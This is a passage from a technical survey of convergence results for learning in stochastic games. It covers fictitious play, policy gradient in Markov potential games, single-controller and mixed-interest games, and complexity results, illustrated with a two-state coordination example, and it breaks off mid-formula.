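One example has two players, two states and a discount factor γ of 1/2. In state 1 each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each gets 2 and play stays in state 1. If both choose B, each gets 1 and play moves to state 2, where there are no choices, each player gets 5 and play returns to state 1. If they choose differently, both get 0 and play stays in state 1.

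If both players always choose A, state 1 is worth 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. If both always choose B, the values satisfy v(1) = 1 + v(2)/2 and v(2) = 5 + v(1)/2, so state 1 is worth 4.67 and state 2 is worth 7.33. A single planner would choose B. But both policies are equilibria, because a player who deviates alone causes a mismatch, which gives no reward and delays all future rewards by a round. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 0.593 and state 1 is worth only 2.37.

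In the auxiliary stage game at state 1, matching on A is worth 2 + v(1)/2, matching on B is worth 1 + v(2)/2, and a mismatch is worth v(1)/2. So A is the best reply if the other player chooses it with probability above

θ = c/(2 + c), where c = 1 + [v(2) − v(1)]/2.

The threshold θ depends on the estimates of future value. The table's last column gives the share of starting points from which best-response dynamics would end at A if these estimates stayed fixed.

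| Estimates of v(1) and v(2) | Threshold θ | Basin of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (future ignored) | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 and 7 (both always choose A) | 5/9 | 0.36 |
| 4.67 and 7.33 (both always choose B) | 7/13 | 0.40 |

The boundary between the basins therefore moves while the players learn. Suppose that at the start player 1 chooses A with probability 0.55, player 2 always chooses B, and both estimates are zero. If the estimates stay at zero, player 2's probability of A rises past 1/3 before player 1's falls to 1/3, and play ends at A. If the estimates move as fast as the strategies, v(2) rises quickly and pushes θ up to 0.43 after about a quarter of a unit of time. By then player 1's probability of A has also fallen to 0.43 and player 2's is only 0.23, so both then move toward B.

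Faster value learning does not always lead to the better policy. If both players start at 1/2 with value estimates of zero, they end at A even when the estimates update as fast as the strategies. They then correctly estimate that matching on B would be worth 4.5 instead of 4, but neither gains by switching alone.

### Why the value update need not contract

Shapley's proof relies on the fact that a zero-sum matrix game has only one value, which changes by no more than the largest change in its payoffs. A game with common payoffs can have several equilibria, so the value of a state depends on which one the players reach. For example, suppose both players currently choose A with probability 0.4 and v(1) = 0. If v(2) is slightly below 2/3, then θ is slightly below 0.4, so both players move to A and the new estimate for state 1 is 2. If v(2) is slightly above 2/3, both move to B and the new estimate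 is 4/3. An arbitrarily small change in the estimate for state 2 can therefore change the next estimate for state 1 by 2/3.

We also cannot simply treat the long-run payoff as the potential of an ordinary game, because it is not linear in each player's probabilities, as Monderer and Shapley's proof requires. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, the value of state 1 is

V(p, q) = [8pq + 14(1 − p)(1 − q)] / [2 + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

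### Values that almost never fall

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, proved that a version of fictitious play converges. In each state, players track the frequencies of past actions and play a best reply in the auxiliary stage game. They also move the estimate v(s) towards the payoff that the current frequencies would earn in that game. Because the players have a common payoff, if they start with the same estimates, their estimates stay the same as each other's, so the auxiliary stage games also have common payoffs.

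The proof is easiest to follow in continuous time. Let g(s) be the payoff of the auxiliary stage game at the current frequencies minus v(s), and let κ be the speed of value learning relative to strategies, so that dv(s)/dt = κg(s). The payoff of the stage game changes for two reasons. As players move towards best replies, they raise it at a rate G(s), the sum of their possible gains, which is never negative. Changes in the estimates for the next states also affect it. Together,

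dg(s)/dt = G(s) + κ·[γ Σ p(s′)g(s′) − g(s)],

where p(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ under the current frequencies. Suppose some g(s) is negative, and let −m be the lowest. In that state the sum is at least −m, so the bracket is at least (1 − γ)m and g(s) rises. This gives dm/dt ≤ −κ(1 − γ)m, so m shrinks exponentially, and the total amount by which any estimate can ever fall is at most m(0)/(1 − γ).

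The estimates are bounded, so if their total fall is finite, their total rise is too, and they converge. The stage-game payoffs are also bounded, so the players' gains have a finite sum and G(s) goes to zero. If κ has an infinite integral over time, g(s) must also go to zero, since otherwise v(s) would keep changing. In the limit, nobody can gain in any auxiliary stage game and the estimates are correct, so the policies form a stationary equilibrium. In discrete play, all players move at once, which adds an error of order 1/n² in round n. These errors have a finite sum and do not affect the conclusion.

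Baudin and Laraki prove that play converges with probability one to the set of stationary equilibria, however players break ties. The value estimate for each state converges, but the frequencies could still drift among equilibria with those values. The theorem assumes that, for some T, play can get from any state to any other in exactly T rounds, whatever the players do. The two-state example fails this condition because play never leaves state 1 if both players always choose A. A second version of the rule updates the frequencies for all states in every round and doesn't need this condition, but it is an algorithm for computing equilibria rather than a way of playing the game.

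Baudin and Laraki give no bound on the speed of convergence. Convergence can be slow, since an identical-interest stochastic game with one state is an ordinary potential game, and fictitious play needs millions of rounds to reach equilibrium in the staircase game with six actions per player.

### One timescale or two

The proof works for any constant κ up to 1, so players can update their values as fast as their frequencies, with steps of 1/n for both. They do not need the two-timescale scheme from earlier work on zero-sum games, in which value estimates change more and more slowly relative to strategies.

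Baudin and Laraki's single-timescale result is weaker for zero-sum games. With a constant κ, the changing estimates keep pushing the duality gap up, so the continuous-time process only reaches profiles where no player can gain more than a constant times κ by deviating. To reach exact equilibrium, players can start with κ = 1 and halve it at times they can compute in advance. Play then converges with probability one, but values end up moving more slowly than strategies, so the process no longer has a single timescale.

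Baudin and Laraki extend the theorem to players who start with different estimates of the states' values, as long as their payoffs are the same up to a constant. They could not extend it to the rule of Sayin and colleagues, in which each player values a state at the payoff they would get from their own best reply. Under that rule, players with identical payoffs can form different estimates, and their auxiliary stage games then no longer have a common payoff.

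### Learning both classes from payoffs alone

These rules require players to see one another's actions and to know the transition probabilities. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, remove both requirements. Each player sees only the state and their own payoffs, and uses the same rule whether the others are partners or an opponent. Players keep payoff estimates qᵢ(s, a) for their own actions and value estimates vᵢ(s). They update both as in decentralized Q-learning, but choose actions from a separate policy instead of by the logit rule. In every state, the policy moves in small steps towards playing the action with the highest qᵢ, with a small probability ε of a uniformly random action. In round k, the step size is 1/k for the values and shrinks more slowly for the q-estimates and the policy. For example,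 k^(−0.6) for the q-estimates and k^(−0.95) for the policy meet the conditions for both classes of game. With these three timescales, the q-estimates track the other players' policies, and the policies adjust to slowly moving values.

Donmez and colleagues prove that, with probability one, play approaches policies at which no player can gain more than 2εr/(1 − γ)² by changing policy alone, where r is the largest payoff in absolute value. With the example's payoffs and discount factor, this bound is 40ε, so guaranteeing a gain of at most 0.1 requires an exploration probability of at most 0.25%. The theorem also assumes that every state can follow every other in a single round, whatever the players do. To meet this assumption, the example would need a small chance of each missing transition.

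For zero-sum games, the proof follows the earlier ones and uses Shapley's contraction. For identical interests, it uses the near-monotone growth of values, which is harder to prove here because the players' estimates differ. The step-size conditions keep policies moving slowly enough for each player's q-estimates to track the common payoffs. Every policy already contains the random exploration component, so moving towards the best action never lowers a player's payoff according to their own estimates. Moving towards a logit reply can lower it if the current policy puts more weight on the best action than the logit reply does.

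### Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, the players' payoffs may differ, but one function Φ measures every player's incentive to change policy. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, require that for every player i, every starting state s, all policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ and all policies π₋ᵢ of the others,

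Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the player's long-run payoff. Equivalently, Vᵢ is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies. With identical interests, Φ is the common payoff. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

The definition concerns long-run payoffs, and a potential for the immediate payoffs at each state does not imply it. A bonus that depends only on what the others do cannot affect a player's incentives in an ordinary potential game, but it can in a stochastic game, because the player can steer play towards states where the bonus is available. Suppose that in the two-state example player 2 gets an extra 1 in every round in which player 1 chooses A in state 1. The immediate payoffs at state 1 still have a potential. But if player 1 chooses A half the time, player 2's bonuses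 add up to 1 if player 2 always chooses A and 0.8 if player 2 always chooses B, because matching on B takes play away from state 1.

Zhang, Ren and Li (2022), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, give a test for such cases. In a Markov potential game, if players change policies one at a time and return to where they started, the changes in the moving players' payoffs must add up to zero. In the example, both players start at B. Player 1 switches to choosing A half the time, player 2 switches to always choosing A, then player 1 switches back, and finally player 2 does. The payoff changes add up to 0.2, so the game with the bonus is not a Markov potential game. Zhang, Ren and Li use a similar loop for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state records whether both players cooperated in the previous round.

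Leonardos and colleagues show that the failure can be more severe. In their example, each round's payoffs depend only on the state. Player 1 gets 2 in state 0, and player 2 gets 2 in state 1. Play stays in the same state if the actions match and switches if they differ. In state 0 player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state. The stochastic game has no equilibrium in pure policies.

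Each of the following conditions makes a potential at every state sufficient:

- The players' actions do not affect the transitions. How often play visits each state is then the same for all policies, and the game is a collection of potential games.
- No player can influence the discounted total of the terms that separate their payoffs from the state potentials. This holds if those terms are constants, and in particular if all payoffs are identical.
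- Each player has a private state that depends only on their own previous state and action, and bases their actions only on that state. The potential must record payoff changes when a player's own state and action change together.

Under the third condition, a player can't influence the others' states or actions, so it can't affect the bonuses. In Zhang, Ren and Li's example, devices share a radio channel. Each device's state is its battery level, its action is its transmission power, and its payoff depends on the interference from the others.

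A Markov potential game also need not have a potential at every state. Leonardos and colleagues construct one in which the players' payoffs at one state add up to a constant, so their interests there are opposed. In the next state, each player receives what the other just earned, adjusted for discounting, so both get the same total over the two rounds.

### Why independent policy gradient reaches an equilibrium

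Independent policy gradient is gradient play with whole policies and long-run payoffs. The derivative of player i's payoff with respect to the probability of action a in state s is

d(s)·qᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time that play spends in state s, and qᵢ(s, a) is the long-run payoff from choosing a there once and then returning to the current policy. In a Markov potential game, this formula also gives the derivative of Φ, so when all players step at the same time, they together perform gradient ascent on Φ. The gradient of Φ changes at a limited rate, so Φ rises at every step if the steps are small enough. Larger steps could overshoot, as they do when drivers in a congestion game all switch roads together.

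Gradient ascent stops at stationary points, where no small change raises Φ. At these points every player's policy is a best reply to the others', as in the zero-sum case. If a player could gain by changing policy, then in some state some action would have a higher qᵢ than the player's current value there. Choosing that action slightly more often would raise the payoff if d(s) is positive. The stationary points are therefore exactly the equilibria. Zhang, Ren and Li prove this for all stochastic games in which play visits every state with positive probability under every policy, which is true if the game can start in any state. The potential then ensures that play approaches these points instead of circling them.

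In the two-state example, gradient ascent uses the actual long-run payoffs from the beginning. It reaches the better policy B from (1/2, 1/2) but A from a start such as (0.7, 0.7), because the mixed equilibrium at 0.593 separates the two basins along the diagonal p = q. Two-timescale fictitious play goes from (1/2, 1/2) to A if its value estimates begin at zero, because it leaves out the payoff of 5 in state 2 until strategies have settled.

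### Rates

Leonardos and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, some profile within the first O(1/ε²) steps is an ε-equilibrium. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that the average squared gap is at most ε² after O(1/ε²) steps, where the gap is the most any player could gain by deviating. Their bound on the number of steps is proportional to the total number of actions of all players, not to the number of action combinations, which is exponential in the number of players. The bound can still be very loose. For the two-state example with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a random starting state, it is about 33,000/ε² steps, or 330 million for ε = 0.01, but gradient ascent from (1/2, 1/2) with the paper's step size of 1/64 reaches policy B in roughly 220 steps.

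If players have to estimate gradients from sampled play, both papers give bounds of order 1/ε⁶. The players must keep choosing every action with some minimum probability, or the estimates become too noisy.

The bounds also depend on the largest ratio between how often two policies visit the same state. This ratio can be huge when some states are hard to reach, and players then get almost no signal from the gradient about how to act in those states. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) gives sharper rates and covers games with many states. Donmez and colleagues note that its convergence results apply to zero-sum stochastic games as well as to Markov potential games.

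Natural policy gradient also deals with weak signals, by rescaling the gradient so that players learn at full speed even in rarely visited states and for rarely used actions. With exact payoffs, it is the same as running multiplicative weights in every state with payoffs qᵢ(s, a). Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* that Φ never falls if the step is small enough. In their congestion game, where four players move through a network, policy gradient took about 2,000 iterations to converge and natural policy gradient took about 50. With five or more players, policy gradient had not converged after 3,000 iterations, while natural policy gradient needed fewer than 100 even with eight.

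Fox and colleagues do not prove a convergence rate. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that independent natural policy gradient reaches an ε-equilibrium in O(1/ε) iterations, the same order as for a single decision-maker. The result assumes exact payoffs and a positive suboptimality gap, which measures how much better the best action in a state is than the alternatives. The constant in the bound can be very large when the gap is small.

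### A set, a point, or almost every start

When the gap converges to zero, policies approach the set of equilibria but need not settle on one. Fox and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient converges to a single equilibrium, assuming that the rule's fixed points are isolated and that every action starts with positive probability. The second condition is needed because an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, as under replicator dynamics.

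Ordinary policy gradient with exact gradients and small enough constant steps has a stronger guarantee. It converges to a single equilibrium from every start, even if the equilibria form a continuum. This follows from a 2013 theorem by Hedy Attouch, Jérôme Bolte and Benar Svaiter, which shows that projected gradient methods with such steps converge to a single point when the function and the constraints can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. The theorem applies because Φ is a ratio of polynomials in the players' probabilities.

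This equilibrium can still be unstable. When Φ is the discounted sum of a potential for each round, Zhang, Ren and Li show that strict equilibria are strict local maxima of Φ, and that an equilibrium in which every player uses every action in every state is a saddle point unless Φ is constant. At such a fully mixed equilibrium, each player's actions are all equally good, so Φ does not change if one player changes strategy alone. If the equilibrium were a local maximum, a small change by one player would lead to a point with the same maximal value, which would also be a fully mixed equilibrium. A second player could then change strategy without changing Φ, and so on for the remaining players. Φ would therefore be constant near the equilibrium and, because it is a ratio of polynomials, constant everywhere.

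Their theorem does not cover equilibria in which players mix in only some states, or pure equilibria that are not strict. It therefore does not show that almost every start leads to a pure equilibrium, a result that Swenson and colleagues proved for best-response dynamics in almost all ordinary potential games.

Even strict equilibria can differ widely in value. In a coordination game with four states, Zhang, Ren and Li found 13 strict equilibria, and different random starts led to different total payoffs.

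If players keep making rare mistakes, they can avoid inferior equilibria in the long run. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) studies Markov potential games with a fixed number of rounds. Players estimate the long-run payoffs of their actions and apply log-linear learning to them separately in every state and round. As the probability of mistakes goes to zero, play concentrates on the policies that maximise the potential. Suppose the two-state game starts in state 1 and lasts two rounds without discounting. In the last round, matching on A in state 1 gives 2 and matching on B gives 1, so the rule selects A. In the first round, matching on A is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and matching on B is worth 1 + 5 = 6, so the rule selects B. As in ordinary potential games, the result covers only the long-run share of time spent on each policy.

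### Approximate potentials

Few stochastic games have an exact potential. In a Markov α-potential game, when one player changes policy, the change in that player's payoff and the change in the potential Φ differ by at most α. Any policies that maximise Φ therefore form an α-equilibrium. In the two-state game with the bonus, player 1's long-run payoff is such a potential with α ≈ 0.20. Every finite game meets this definition if α is large enough, so the concept is useful only when α is small compared with the payoffs.

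*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) analyses a version of natural policy gradient for players who observe the state and their own costs. After every round, each player updates its policy only in the state just visited. With high probability, the average gap over T rounds is of order T^(−2/15), plus terms that do not shrink with T. If players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the T^(−2/15) term improves to T^(−1/4).

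The remaining terms depend on α, on any bias in the players' estimates, and on how strongly a single player's action can affect the next state. This influence on the state can keep the bound away from zero even when the potential is exact and the estimates are unbiased. The result is therefore most useful when individual players have little influence on the state, as in congestion games with many users. The online estimates also generally amplify errors in the potential. If Φ is a discounted sum of per-round potentials, α enters the bound only once, as an additive term.

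### Players with independent states

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, consider players who each have a private state that no other player can influence, and who receive only noisy observations of that state. An optimal policy might depend on the entire history of observations, but Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that old information loses its relevance exponentially fast, so each player can act on a short window of recent observations and actions. The game played with these windows is close to a potential game, and players reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating. The number of samples needed does not grow exponentially with the number of players, but it grows faster than any polynomial in the required accuracy.

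Independent states alone do not make Nash equilibria easy to learn when the game has no potential. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies players who care about their long-run average payoff and see only their own states and payoffs. Their payoffs may depend in any way on everyone's states and actions. The average regret falls like T^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed policy while the others' play stayed the same. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices can be correlated through their shared history. Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard in these games, as it is in ordinary games.

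If the game is variationally stable, current policies do converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium with a probability that can be made arbitrarily high. Roughly, variational stability requires that the players' combined payoff gradients point towards the equilibrium from every profile. This rules out games with several strict equilibria, such as the two-state example, because gradients near one strict equilibrium point towards it and not towards the others.

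## Stochastic games that mix cooperation and conflict

The convergence proofs for stochastic games rely on a contraction if the players' interests are opposed and on a rising common payoff if they are aligned. Many games have neither property. For example, two firms may compete for customers in one period and both gain from a larger market in the next, so their interests are opposed in some states and aligned in others. Learning can cycle forever in such games, but it converges in some of them, mainly if only one player at a time influences the next state or if the players limit themselves to pure policies.

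### How the future can turn a zero-sum state into any game

Suppose that in state s player 1 gets r(a) from the action pair a, and player 2 gets −r(a). The next state depends on a, and both players value it equally, at w(a). The payoffs in the auxiliary stage game are then

r(a) + γw(a) for player 1 and −r(a) + γw(a) for player 2.

Now take any two-player game with payoffs A(a) and B(a). The stage game is exactly this game if

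r = (A − B)/2 and w = (A + B)/(2γ).

Every two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum part and a common part, in which both players get the same payoff. Here the immediate payoffs are the zero-sum part and the future payoffs are the common part. The stage game, which combines immediate and future payoffs, can therefore be any two-player game, even if the immediate payoffs in every state are either zero-sum or identical.

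Shapley's game is an example. Let γ = 1/2. In state 1 each player names a number, and the table shows what player 2 pays player 1. "Bonus" means play moves to a state where both players get 1, and otherwise it moves to a state where both get 0. Neither player has a choice in these two states, and play then returns to state 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2, bonus | 0 | −1/2, bonus |
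| Row 2 | −1/2, bonus | 1/2, bonus | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | −1/2, bonus | 1/2, bonus |

A bonus in the next round is worth 1/2 now. If both players name 1, player 1 therefore expects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and player 2 expects −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. These payoffs match Shapley's game, as do those in the other cells. The value of returning to state 1 adds the same amount to all of a player's payoffs, so it doesn't affect best replies. Players who know what the bonus is worth are therefore using fictitious play in Shapley's game, however fast they update their other estimates. If they start at (1,1), their action frequencies in state 1 cycle forever. Two-timescale learning can't prevent this, because the stage game is already fixed.

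Even if the players' payoffs sum to zero in every state, the game as a whole is not zero-sum when the players have different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, as Sayin (2022) points out in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*. If the next state is worth u to player 1 and −u to player 2, the payoffs in the stage game are r + γ₁u and −r − γ₂u, which sum to (γ₁ − γ₂)u. Setting u = (A + B)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and r = A − γ₁u again produces any game (A, B).

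### When one player controls the next state

In the example, the bonus depends on both players' numbers. Sayin studies games with turn-based controllers, where in each state only one player's action determines the probabilities of the next state. All players still act at the same time, and all their actions can affect the immediate payoffs.

Suppose that player 1 controls state s and the immediate payoffs there are r and −r. The stage game then has the payoffs

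r(a₁, a₂) + f₁(a₁) and −r(a₁, a₂) + f₂(a₁),

where f₁ and f₂ are the players' discounted future values. Player 2 cannot influence f₂, so replacing it with −f₁ leaves player 2's incentives unchanged. The payoffs now add up to zero. If the immediate payoffs are identical, replacing f₂ with f₁ gives a game with identical payoffs. This second replacement works for any number of players.

For example, suppose the players play matching pennies in state 1, with γ = 1/2. If player 1 shows heads, both players get 1 in the next round, and if player 1 shows tails, both get 0. Play then returns to state 1. The stage game is not zero-sum, because both players gain an extra 1/2 when player 1 shows heads. Player 2 can't affect this bonus, so player 2's incentives are those of ordinary matching pennies, and player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 in equilibrium. Player 2 shows heads with probability 3/8,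 which offsets player 1's extra incentive to show heads. Fictitious play converges to this equilibrium.

The replacement makes each stage game harmless as long as the future values are fixed, but they change during learning. The two earlier ways of controlling them require the players to have the same kind of interests in every state. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, address this problem for games in which one player controls the transitions in all states. They prove that a single two-timescale rule converges both in two-player zero-sum games and in identical-interest games with any number of players. Each player keeps separate estimates of future value, which Baudin and Laraki could not allow in their identical-interest theorem. With a single controller, if all players start from the same estimates, the other players' estimates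 can differ from the controller's only by amounts that those players' own actions do not affect.

The theorem also covers players with different payoffs if the controller's payoff serves as a potential, meaning that when another player switches actions, the controller's immediate payoff changes by the same amount as that player's own. The players must know the transition probabilities and update their estimates for all states in every round. When players have identical interests, the proof that beliefs converge assumes that the limiting stage games have at most countably many equilibria.

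### Learning in ever longer epochs

If the structure differs between states, Sayin controls the future values by having the players learn backwards from the end. Play is divided into epochs that last one round, then two, then three, and so on. Players treat the last round of every epoch as if the game ended there, so only immediate payoffs count. For each state, they keep separate beliefs and payoff estimates for the last round of an epoch, the second-last round, and so on, and carry these over to the next epoch. They choose their actions by stochastic fictitious play.

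In the corrected version of the paper, Sayin proves convergence with probability one by induction backward from the last round. The last-round game at each state has fixed payoffs and is either a two-player zero-sum game or an identical-interest game, so beliefs about it converge to a smoothed equilibrium. The value of each state in the last round therefore converges, and so do the payoffs of the stage games one round earlier. By the replacement argument, these games have the incentives of zero-sum or identical-interest games, so beliefs about them converge too. The same step works for any fixed number of rounds before the end.

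The argument treats each state separately, so the players' payoffs can be opposed in one state and identical in another, and the players can have different discount factors. A path of possible transitions must connect any two states. The step sizes must meet the usual conditions, but the value estimates need not move more slowly than the beliefs. In identical-interest states, the players' choices must be noisy enough for the smoothed equilibria to be isolated points.

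The theorem does not imply that play is close to equilibrium in most rounds. It concerns a fixed number of rounds before the end of an epoch, and the epochs keep growing. After a million rounds they are about 1,400 rounds long, so the last 51 rounds make up less than 4% of an epoch. The first round of each epoch has more rounds left in its epoch than any earlier round had, so the players have no experience with it. In that round they start with uniform beliefs and ignore the future.

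The rule also needs ever more memory and needs all players to switch epochs at the same time. They must know the transition probabilities and see one another's actions, although Sayin sketches versions without these two requirements. If the players limit the length of the epochs to save memory, they reach only a neighbourhood of a smoothed equilibrium.

### Why stationary equilibria are harder to reach

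The strategies that the players learn depend on how many rounds are left, and they may not converge as that number grows. Suppose player 1 acts in state X and player 2 in state Y, with γ = 1/2. Each can either quit or move to the other state for a payoff of 0 to both. Quitting at X gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −4. Quitting at Y gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of −1. After a player quits, ten idle rounds pass before play returns to X, so later play has almost no effect on the choices.

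Player 1 prefers to go on only if player 2 would then quit, since 4/2 is more than 1. Player 2 prefers to go on only if player 1 would then go on, since otherwise player 2 gets −4/2 instead of −1. Working backwards from the last round gives a pattern that repeats every four rounds.

| Rounds left after this one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at X | quit | quit | go on | go on | quit | quit |
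| Player 2 at Y | go on | quit | quit | go on | go on | quit |

When the noise is small, Sayin's rule learns this pattern. In the stationary equilibrium, by contrast, both players continue with probability about 4/7 each time.

In general, such stationary equilibria are hard to find. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves this for games like this one, in which one player's action in each state determines everybody's payoffs and the next state. For some constant ε > 0, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players and γ = 1/2. Here, an ε-equilibrium means that no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the starting state. If this only has to hold on average over a given distribution of starting states, the problem is PPAD-hard for an accuracy that shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the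 number of states. Hardness at constant accuracy then depends on an unproved conjecture about PPAD.

The proof gives the controller of each state two actions and uses the probability of one of them to represent a number. Small groups of states give the players incentives that make these numbers satisfy the gates of a circuit. Any stationary equilibrium therefore contains a solution to the circuit. Finding such a solution is PPAD-hard, so finding a stationary equilibrium is too.

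Sayin's theorem applies to these games if play connects all the states. In each state the other player's action does not matter, so we can replace that player's payoffs with the negative of the controller's and get a zero-sum state. The two results are compatible because they concern different equilibria. If a strategy may depend on the round, we can work backwards from a distant last round, and at each step the controller only has to pick the best action. With γ = 1/2 and discounted totals scaled to lie between −1 and 1, eight rounds are enough that nobody can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy. A stationary policy has to be a best reply to the same policy in all later rounds, so there is no last round to start from. Sayin's theorem also gives no bound on how long learning takes.

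Stationary policies can be hard to compute even when one player controls all transitions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal in each state can coordinate the players' actions, is PPAD-complete in such games even with two players and two actions each. For equilibria that must hold from every state, the proof constructs a game in which the other player wants to match the controller's action, while the controller's immediate payoff doesn't depend on its own action. These payoffs are not equivalent to those of a zero-sum or potential game, so Sayin's theorem does not cover them. But if the players may draw a joint policy once, using a shared random number, and follow it from then on, no-regret learning finds a coarse correlated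 equilibrium efficiently.

### Private states and networks

Two other structures limit how one player's action can affect another's future. *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) introduces additive-reward product games, in which each player controls its own state, which everyone can see. A player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each player's state, and each term can depend on everyone's actions. If the future values split in the same way, each part depends on only one player's action, and the replacement argument works again. Games with one controller are a special case, but games with turn-based controllers generally are not.

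Players divide play into episodes of a fixed length M and treat the last round of each as final. They see only the state and their own payoffs, and each uses a form of Q-learning with logit choices and separate estimates for each round of the episode. Sayin proves that with probability one they come close to an equilibrium in three cases:

- two-player games that are zero-sum or have identical interests;
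- two-player additive-reward product games whose immediate payoffs have the incentives of a zero-sum or a potential game;
- additive-reward product games with more players, if the payoffs are sums over pairs of players and each pair's game has such incentives.

The players approach a pattern of play that repeats every M rounds. Longer episodes reduce the error from ignoring the future in the last round, but not the error from the noise in the logit rule. The result also holds for players who care about their long-run average payoff, a case that the theorems based on discounting do not cover.

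In a networked separable game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate games with neighbours on a network. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) assumes that all players' payoffs add up to zero in every state, although those of a single pair need not. Only players who are neighbours of everyone else may influence the next state, and each of them must affect its probabilities separately. Each player's future value then also splits into terms for pairs of players. These values add up to zero across players, so every stage game is still a zero-sum game on the network.

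Ma's rule is optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy penalty. With N players, H rounds and at most A actions per player, the current policies form an ε-equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to N²H³(log A)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. All players must know the whole game and see one another's policies after every iteration. The result covers only games with a fixed number of rounds because finding stationary equilibria in the infinite-horizon version is PPAD-hard.

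### Rules that look for pure policies

A stochastic game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of pure stationary policies, the players can reach an equilibrium through some sequence of strict best replies, with one player changing policy at a time. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) lists games with identical interests and Markov potential games with finitely many states as special cases. The definition requires only one such sequence from each start, so other sequences may cycle.

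Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, prove that players who see only the state, their own actions and their own costs can reach an equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic stochastic game. The players keep their policies fixed during long phases, apart from occasional random actions, so each faces an unchanging environment and can use Q-learning to find a best reply. At the end of a phase, a player with a better policy available switches only with some probability. There is therefore always a chance that only the next player on a path to equilibrium switches, and play eventually follows such a path to its end.

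The equilibrium can be a bad one. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, modify the rule so that players remember their recent costs and explore more when they are doing worse than the best they have seen. If all players strictly prefer the same policies to all others, play settles on those policies. Their result on convergence with probability one assumes target costs, fixed in advance, that separate the best policies from the rest.

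Sayin notes in the 2023 paper that weakly acyclic stochastic games beyond those with identical interests are hard to find, because the payoffs in each state can be weakly acyclic while the whole game is not. The version of Shapley's game above is not weakly acyclic because it has no pure equilibrium. Under every pure policy, at least one player can gain by switching.

The learning rule in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) does not need the game to be weakly acyclic, but the players must communicate. In each phase, every player picks a pure policy at random, plays it with occasional random actions, and estimates both its payoff and the best payoff it could have had against the others. At the end of the phase, each player broadcasts a single bit that means "content" or "discontent". A player can be content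 only if its best reply would raise its payoff by no more than a tolerance it has chosen. If so, it reports "content" with a probability that rises exponentially with a welfare score based on its payoff.

The probability that all players are content is the product of their individual probabilities, so this happens most often at the approximate equilibrium with the highest total welfare. After enough phases, each player commits to the policy they played most often when everyone was content. In an online version, players also broadcast a second bit to signal whether they want to explore in the next phase, and everyone explores if anyone wants to.

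Kiremitci and colleagues bound the expected loss of welfare over T rounds by a term of order log T plus a term proportional to εT, where ε is the probability of random actions. They assume that a pure approximate equilibrium exists, that only one such equilibrium has the highest welfare, and that no policy lies exactly at the edge of the players' tolerance. The version of Shapley's game fails these conditions at any tolerance. Under every pure policy some player could gain 4/3 by switching, so no pure joint policy satisfies both players when their tolerances are below 4/3. At 4/3 or above, six policies share the highest total payoff.

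This is random search, like Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled rules. With two players, two actions and ten states, the players try the best joint policy only about once in a million random phases.

### Guarantees near a strict equilibrium

Another approach is to start near an equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, study games that end at random times and then start again, with players adjusting their policies between games. Let v(π) contain the gradients of all players' payoffs, each taken with respect to the player's own policy. An equilibrium π* is stable if

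⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0

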